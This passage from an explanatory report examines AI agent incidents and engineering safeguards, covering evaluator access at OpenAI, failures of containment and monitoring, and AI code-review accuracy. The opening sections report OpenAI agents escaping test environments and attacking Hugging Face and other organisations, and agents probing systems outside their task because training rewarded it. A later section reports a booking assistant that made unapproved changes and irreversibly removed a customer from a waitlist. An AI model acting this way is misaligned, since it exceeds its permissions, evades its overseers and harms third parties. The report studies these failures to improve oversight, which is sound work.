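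The terms OpenAI agreed on 16 November give the evaluators less access than employees have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give them the same access as employees. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months, far longer than the Hugging Face investigators had. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

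That last restriction matters for studying how a company detects and responds to failures, because an outsider would learn why staff let the run continue on 27 June mainly by talking to them. According to The Decoder's summary, METR's list of what a thorough independent investigation needs includes staff interviews, complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved.

California may obtain such evidence through a lawsuit, which can reveal internal records that a voluntary agreement does not cover. In November, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and that the company's culture put growth before safety.

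### Practice lag or ordinary mistakes

Anthropic's incidents are the better example of an ordinary mistake with larger consequences. An open internet connection on a machine that is supposed to be offline was a fault long before AI agents existed, and engineers can find one with existing practices. An older model would probably have done much less with the same connection. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend.

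The attack on Hugging Face fits practice lag better. OpenAI's agents found flaws that nobody knew about, so routine updates alone would not have contained them. The company had changed what its models could do and how many ran together, but had not extended its reasoning monitors to these runs or decided what agent behaviour would require a stop. If its claim about the new monitor is right, checks better suited to these runs would have caught the problem in time. Some of the failures were familiar, though, such as giving agents access to a shared service through which they could reach other systems.

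OpenAI gives both explanations for separate incidents at two outside testing companies, which it attributes to test configurations and controls "combined with the advancing capabilities" of its models. The September tests support that view, because agents escaped through both unknown flaws and configuration errors. Careful configuration would be enough if ordinary mistakes were the whole problem, but researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

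Training is one reason for these failures. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of its research model's training runs because they sometimes earned rewards. Closing a connection does not remove that tendency. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it identified its target as real, while an older one continued. This is somewhat encouraging, but Anthropic cautions that the evidence comes from three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

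The evidence on isolation supports both explanations, while the evidence on monitoring and stopping agents points more towards lag. The late warning to Australia does not require either explanation, because a company can phone a government agency regardless of how capable its models are.

### How far ordinary companies resemble AI developers

Few companies tell agents to break into computers, switch off their safeguards and run tens of thousands of them at once. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could cut the rate of agent attacks on infrastructure in these tests more than 100-fold. If that lowered the rate from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company running 100,000 tasks a month would still expect about one attack a month. Ordinary tasks give agents less reason to attack anything, so the real rate could be far lower,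 but the experiments did not measure it.

The Medicare case is closer to ordinary use because the agent was only looking up public spending, though it too lacked the safeguards of a public model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, describes a milder incident in which someone used an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

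The companies' operational failures are easier to generalise from than their agents' behaviour, because any company can dismiss an alert, assume that a machine is offline or leave a warning in a mailbox that staff check once a day. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies using agents, writes that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is no longer hypothetical, though they do not establish an industry pattern.

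Ordinary companies may also be victims. The accounts address detection at four affected organisations, and only Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. These four are not a fair sample, because developers searching their own records are likely to find intrusions that the victims missed. But by late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI's warning to Australia came 84 days after the event, and an organisation that kept access logs for only 30 days could not have used them to check a warning that late.

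## Changes of practice and the evidence that they work

Most remedies for these failures, such as small changes, narrow permissions and tested backups, predate coding agents. AI reviewers are newer, but researchers have tested them much more directly. The evidence for the older practices comes mostly from surveys, individual failures and arithmetic, so a company that adopts them is often relying on a good argument rather than a measured effect.

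### Small changes, version control and internal platforms

A team that splits a 400-line change into four gives the reviewer less to read at once and has fewer places to look when a release fails. Version control lets the team go back to an earlier version of the code. An internal platform, a shared set of tools for building, testing and releasing software, saves each team from setting up its own safeguards.

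DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) examines whether such practices affect what teams get out of AI. DORA chose 15 candidate practices for its survey of nearly 5,000 people, based on 78 interviews, expert opinion and its own earlier research. It kept seven, which it calls AI capabilities, because where each was present, AI use had a more favourable link with at least one outcome.

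Statisticians call this an interaction, and a simple model of it is:

outcome = a + b × AI + c × practice + d × (AI × practice)

Suppose teams with weak version control rate their performance at 5.0 out of 10 without AI and 5.2 with it, while teams with strong version control go from 6.0 to 7.0. Without AI, the stronger teams are ahead by 1.0, which is c. The interaction d is the difference between the two gains, 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Claims that AI "amplifies" good practice depend on d, because c would be positive even if AI helped both groups equally.

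| Capability | Where AI's link was more favourable | Where it was less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Clear company position on AI | Individual effectiveness, organisational performance, friction, throughput | |
| Good-quality internal data | Organisational performance | |
| Internal data that AI tools can use | Individual effectiveness, code quality | |
| Strong version control | Individual effectiveness, team performance | |
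| Small batches | Product performance, friction | Individual effectiveness |
| Focus on users | Team performance | |
| Good internal platforms | Organisational performance | Friction |

Friction here means how much obstacles hinder a person's work. The table does not include delivery instability, the outcome that matters most for reliability. DORA says that reliance on rollback "does not directly reduce instability", and it links good platforms with slightly more instability, which it considers an acceptable trade-off for faster experimentation. @IT's *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026) summarises DORA's advice as "small batches turn speed into product stability". The survey supports a weaker claim, that AI users who work in small batches report better products and less friction.

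DORA's claim that AI magnifies the dysfunctions of struggling organisations rests on thin evidence. AI use was associated with worse team performance where teams paid little attention to users, but for most of the other capabilities, DORA found only that AI had no clear benefit where the capability was weak. The answers are also self-reported, and 15 practices and ten outcomes allow 150 combinations, a few of which could by chance appear to show that a practice changes AI's effect.

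### Whether good practice protects a team

Faros' *What is AI Engineering?* (2026) claims that organisations with solid engineering practices and strong delivery figures before AI saw the same rise in bugs and incidents as less mature ones, but it gives no breakdown by maturity.

Faros and DORA may both be right, because they measure different outcomes. A mature team could gain more than others in product performance and still have as large a rise in incidents. "The same deterioration" could also mean the same percentage rise or the same number of extra failures. If a mature team's change failure rate rises from 2% to 3% and a weaker team's from 10% to 15%, both rates have risen by half, but the mature team has one more failure per 100 releases and the weaker team has five more. Good practice would still be worth having, even though it did not reduce the percentage rise.

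Two other sources may be relevant to this dispute but do not settle it. In a survey of 820 technology professionals, Perforce (2026) found that 72% of organisations with mature delivery practices had embedded AI across their software work, compared with 18% of those with immature practices. These figures measure how widely organisations use AI, not how often their software fails. In *The velocity trap*, a Thoughtworks podcast, CircleCI's chief technology officer, Rob Zuber, says the wide variation in results between teams stood out in his company's data. Mature delivery practices could explain that variation, but so could the age of the code or the kind of product.

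To decide between the claims, a researcher would need to score each team's practices before it adopted AI, then compare how failures changed in teams with strong and weak practices. Late adopters would serve as a comparison group. The results should include the number of failures as well as the percentage change. Alenezi's simulation suggested that such a test needs nearly 400 teams. Faros has records from more than 4,000, so it may already hold much of the data.

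### How many faults AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer comments on a pull request within minutes, which could relieve overloaded human reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) compared open-source pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people.

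They suspect that noisy comments contributed to the difference. They counted a comment as signal if it contained keywords for important problems, such as crashes or security faults. In 60.2% of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only automated comments, at most 30% of the comments counted as signal. But they did not score the merged pull requests this way, so their data can't show whether the abandoned ones had noisier comments. Maintainers may also have ignored changes they didn't want, leaving only bots to comment. An effective reviewer will also lower the merge rate by finding fatal faults.

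Tests of AI reviewers on known faults are more informative. Researchers take a pull request that introduced a fault people later fixed, and give it to an AI reviewer without mentioning the fault. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this with 174 pull requests from 11 Python projects, and the best systems found about a third of the faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pull requests from 98 public repositories. The best reviewer in that study, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the faults within its first five comments, at an average cost of $2.97 per review.

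Much of the gap between a third and 71.9% comes from differences in the models and faults tested. Pereira and colleagues tested older or smaller models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.2. Human reviewers had caught half of the faults in the larger test before the merge, and these were easier for AI too. Opus 5 found 79.6% of them, but only 64.2% of the faults discovered after the merge. One small model, GPT-5 mini, was run on both tests. It found 33.7% of the faults in the smaller test and about 44% of those in the larger, including 54.7% of the faults caught before the merge and 33.4% of those discovered later. The setups differed, but these results suggest that the larger test was easier, mainly because it included faults that human reviewers had already caught.

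Models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the faults in the larger test, and Opus 5, released about five months later, found 71.9%. But performance fell by up to 25.5% when Yang and colleagues moved to 800 pull requests from two private company repositories. Only 22.8% of the faults in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in public projects, which accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the public fixes in training, but they could not have seen the private ones.

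Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the public faults. The set of faults was built so that people had caught half of them, and Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half (50 + 0.642 × 50 = 82.1). The calculation leaves out faults that nobody has found, and it assumes that people review just as carefully when they know an AI will review too. They also cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor faults, but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

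False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the larger test did not measure how many of the others were correct. If the payment team opens 14 pull requests a day and each comment takes three minutes to check, checking six comments per pull request would take more than four hours a day. Baolin and Harvey recommend giving authors AI feedback while they are still writing the code, so that reviewers do not have to sort through it. That is sensible, though they report no trial of it.

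An AI code reviewer can write useful comments and still miss most faults. Pereira and colleagues rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known faults. A company that asked its developers whether they liked the comments could easily overrate such a tool. The company would learn more by running the tool on old pull requests that later caused incidents.

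### When author and reviewer share blind spots

Many of the pull requests in these tests predate coding agents, so the results are only a rough guide to how well AI reviews AI-written code. An AI author and an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when both come from the same model family, because models in a family share their design and training data. The review then adds much less protection than an independent one would.

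*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked models to modernise old code and then judge whether their new versions behaved the same as the originals. The models approved 83 (31.7%) of the 262 versions in which they had changed the behaviour. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, but another five missed between 20% and 100%. The model with the most errors recognised all of them, while one with fewer recognised none, so how well a model writes code is a poor guide to whether it can check its own work.

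Starting a new session might help a model correct its own errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected the same errors when they seemed to come from someone else. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%. Those models had no separate reasoning stage, so current ones may do better.

A reviewing model from another company might also have different blind spots, but the evidence is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that repeated reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%. If two reviews produce 23 different findings between them, for example, about 12 appear in both, so even a second run of the same model finds something new. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered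 wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models shared more errors.

Yang and colleagues compared repeated reviews by one model with reviews by different models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the faults within five comments. Three reviews by that model found 60.8% when combined, and reviews by three different models found 59.8%, so mixing models brought no extra benefit. Both combinations cost about three and a half times as much as a single review. This leaves open whether mixing models is better for AI-written code, where a different reviewer should help most. A good test would measure the finished code, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) does by counting the faults a reviewer fixes separately from those it introduces.

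### Spending reviewers' hours by risk

If reviewers cannot read every change closely, they can concentrate on those that could do wide damage. Faros recommends choosing these by risk, not by whether AI wrote the code. It also suggests requiring senior reviewers for the parts of the code where incidents start, and limiting the size of pull requests. Amazon took a similar approach in its temporary rules for its most important retail systems. Yang and colleagues would let AI both write and review a change only when the change is narrow and a mistake would matter little.

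Suppose a team has 30 reviewer hours for 100 changes. Twenty of the changes affect payments or customer data, and a fault in one of those costs €50,000. A fault in any of the other 80 costs €500. One change in ten has a fault. Reviewing a change for an hour catches 70% of faults, 18 minutes catches 30%, and seven and a half minutes catches 10%.

| Use of the 30 hours | Risky faults missed | Other faults missed | Expected cost |
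|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes for every change | 1.4 | 5.6 | €72,800 |
| One hour for each risky change, 7.5 minutes for each of the others | 0.6 | 7.2 | €33,600 |

Review by risk cuts the expected cost by more than half, although the team misses more faults in total (7.8 instead of 7.0). The team's change failure rate may therefore rise while its losses fall, which is a reason to record the cost of failures as well as their number.

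The team must also recognise the risky changes. If it mistakenly gives a quarter of them only the short review, the expected cost rises to €48,600. Sorting by risk is still better than giving every change the same review until the team misses about two-thirds of the risky ones. Size alone is a poor guide to risk, since the shop's partial refund is risky but needs only about fifty lines. The files and permissions a change affects are better guides.

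These figures are invented, and the evidence for basing review on risk is indirect. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on larger changes and on faults that were not visible in the changed lines, which supports giving such changes more attention. But people were relatively worse than AI at finding severe faults, and better at finding code that would be hard to maintain. Both people and AI should therefore review risky changes. If all small changes are left to AI, the codebase could gradually become harder to work on, even if each change is harmless.

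### Specifications as an outside check

*The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that without a written specification, an AI reviewer can compare the code only with itself. It may detect that a variable has the wrong type, but it can't detect that the shop meant to refund €18 for the socks. In specification-led development, the team writes down the required behaviour first and merges the agent's change only if it meets those requirements.

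The most dependable form of specification is a set of tests that the agent cannot edit. For partial refunds, a program could generate thousands of random orders and check that total refunds never exceed the payment and that no item's refund exceeds its listed price. A specification protects the shop only against the mistakes its rules cover. The first check would miss the €90 refund for the €20 socks, but the second would catch it.

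Teams can also ask an AI model whether the code meets the written requirement, which is easier than writing tests but less reliable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to find fault with correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. Suppose 90 of 100 changes are correct, and the model rejects 20% of those and eight of the ten faulty ones. Then 18 of its 26 rejections are mistakes, and developers will soon learn to ignore them all.

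The opposite error happens too. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, from the Selenium project, every model approved a faulty condition because it took the pull request's description and a code comment, which both stated what the condition was supposed to do, as evidence that it worked. Running the code might have exposed the fault, but only about 8% of the steps in these reviews involved running code.

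There is good evidence that agents need complete requirements. In the freelance software tasks described earlier, they did far better with the full requirements than with an incomplete request. The evidence that specification-led development makes real software more reliable is much weaker. Open-source projects with better specifications had a smaller share of bug fixes, but they also had more contributors. A trial could test this by randomly assigning a company's features to specification-led or ordinary development, then counting both the faults after release and the hours spent writing specifications.

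### Limiting and undoing what agents do

Narrow permissions work even when an agent misunderstands its instructions, because the agent cannot delete data with a token that doesn't allow deletion. They also get in the way of legitimate work. DORA found that AI use was associated with more friction in organisations with good internal platforms, and suspects that those platforms were blocking inappropriate uses of AI. If so, some complaints about restrictions are a sign that the restrictions work, though a company should still check which ordinary tasks they obstruct.

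Staged release limits the damage from faults that reach production. Suppose a shop pays 1,000 refunds a day, and a new version of its software gets one refund in 200 wrong. A full release would produce about five wrong refunds a day, while a release covering 10% of refunds would produce about one every two days. At that share, the new version would take six days to process the roughly 600 refunds needed for a 95% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

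Faster development can weaken this protection. If the team releases three versions a day and tests each only until the next is released, each version handles about 33 trial refunds, and the chance of seeing the fault falls to 15%. The team could release less often, use a larger share of traffic for the trial, or run several versions side by side. Automatic rollback restores the previous version when errors pass a set limit, but it shortens the response only after monitoring has detected the fault.

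Some actions cannot be rolled back. Reverting the code restores the program, and a backup restores stored data, but neither affects what has already left the company's systems. A shop cannot unsend an email that told 5,000 customers their orders were cancelled, or make people forget a customer's address that an agent published. It can send a correction or ask for the return of money sent by mistake, but these steps repair only some of the harm and depend on other people's cooperation.

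Deleted data is recoverable only if a usable copy survives. If a shop backs up its database at midnight and an agent deletes it at 3 p.m., the backup lacks 15 hours of orders. A separate record of each transaction can supply the missing orders, and a log of the agent's actions helps staff decide where to start the recovery. Regularly practicing a restoration shows whether the process works and how long it takes.

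The useful controls on irreversible actions are those applied beforehand. A company can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, mark records as deleted for a month before erasing them, or require a person's approval. Specialists cited by Playtech say people should keep control of mass deletions, switching off security systems and anything that could expose confidential information.

The best evidence for these controls comes from failures that happened without them. In the PocketOS case, a token with narrower permissions or a delayed deletion would have saved the database. Such cases show that a control can prevent a particular failure, but not how many failures it prevents in a year. DORA's survey found that AI had a more favourable association with team performance where people used rollback often. But frequent rollbacks can also mean frequent failures, so this is weak evidence that rollback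 itself caused the difference.

### AI in incident response

AI agents can also help after a failure. When a service crashes after an update, the cause may be a wrong setting, too little memory, faulty code or a problem at an outside supplier. An agent can search the logs for all of these at once, while an engineer usually has to check them one by one. Playtech describes tools from companies such as DataAgent that diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs, but it cites no measured recovery times. It also notes that DataAgent has shown no independent results for its promised cost savings.

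Incident response agents may find the relevant code more easily than they can work out what is wrong with it. In Yang and colleagues' code review tests, AI reviewers opened the file with the fault in 95.6% of runs but identified the fault in only 56.2%. Incident response agents could have a higher success rate because they start with a known failure and can look at error messages.

The value of a fast diagnosis also depends on what happens when it is wrong. Suppose an engineer working alone needs 60 minutes to repair a fault, and an agent tries a repair within 5 minutes that is right 70% of the time. If a wrong repair does no harm and the engineer then starts from scratch, recovery takes 23 minutes on average (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 65). If a wrong repair causes damage that takes another two hours to undo, the average is 59 minutes, almost as long as the engineer would take alone. An agent can therefore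 reasonably restart a crashed program on its own, but a repair that alters the database should wait for approval.

In PagerDuty's survey, 44% of organisations required human involvement when AI repairs problems affecting customers, and 43% required human oversight when AI coordinates the response between teams. These policies do not show whether the people involved catch mistakes. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. to approve a database repair needs to see what it will change and how to undo it, or the approval adds delay but little protection.

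### Legal deadlines

The law will not force most of these changes soon. The EU has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Whether these duties, which include keeping logs and providing for human oversight, apply to a system depends on its use. They can cover an AI system that screens job applicants, but usually not a coding agent that changes an online shop's refund page. Most companies will therefore have to decide for themselves how closely to check and restrict their coding agents.
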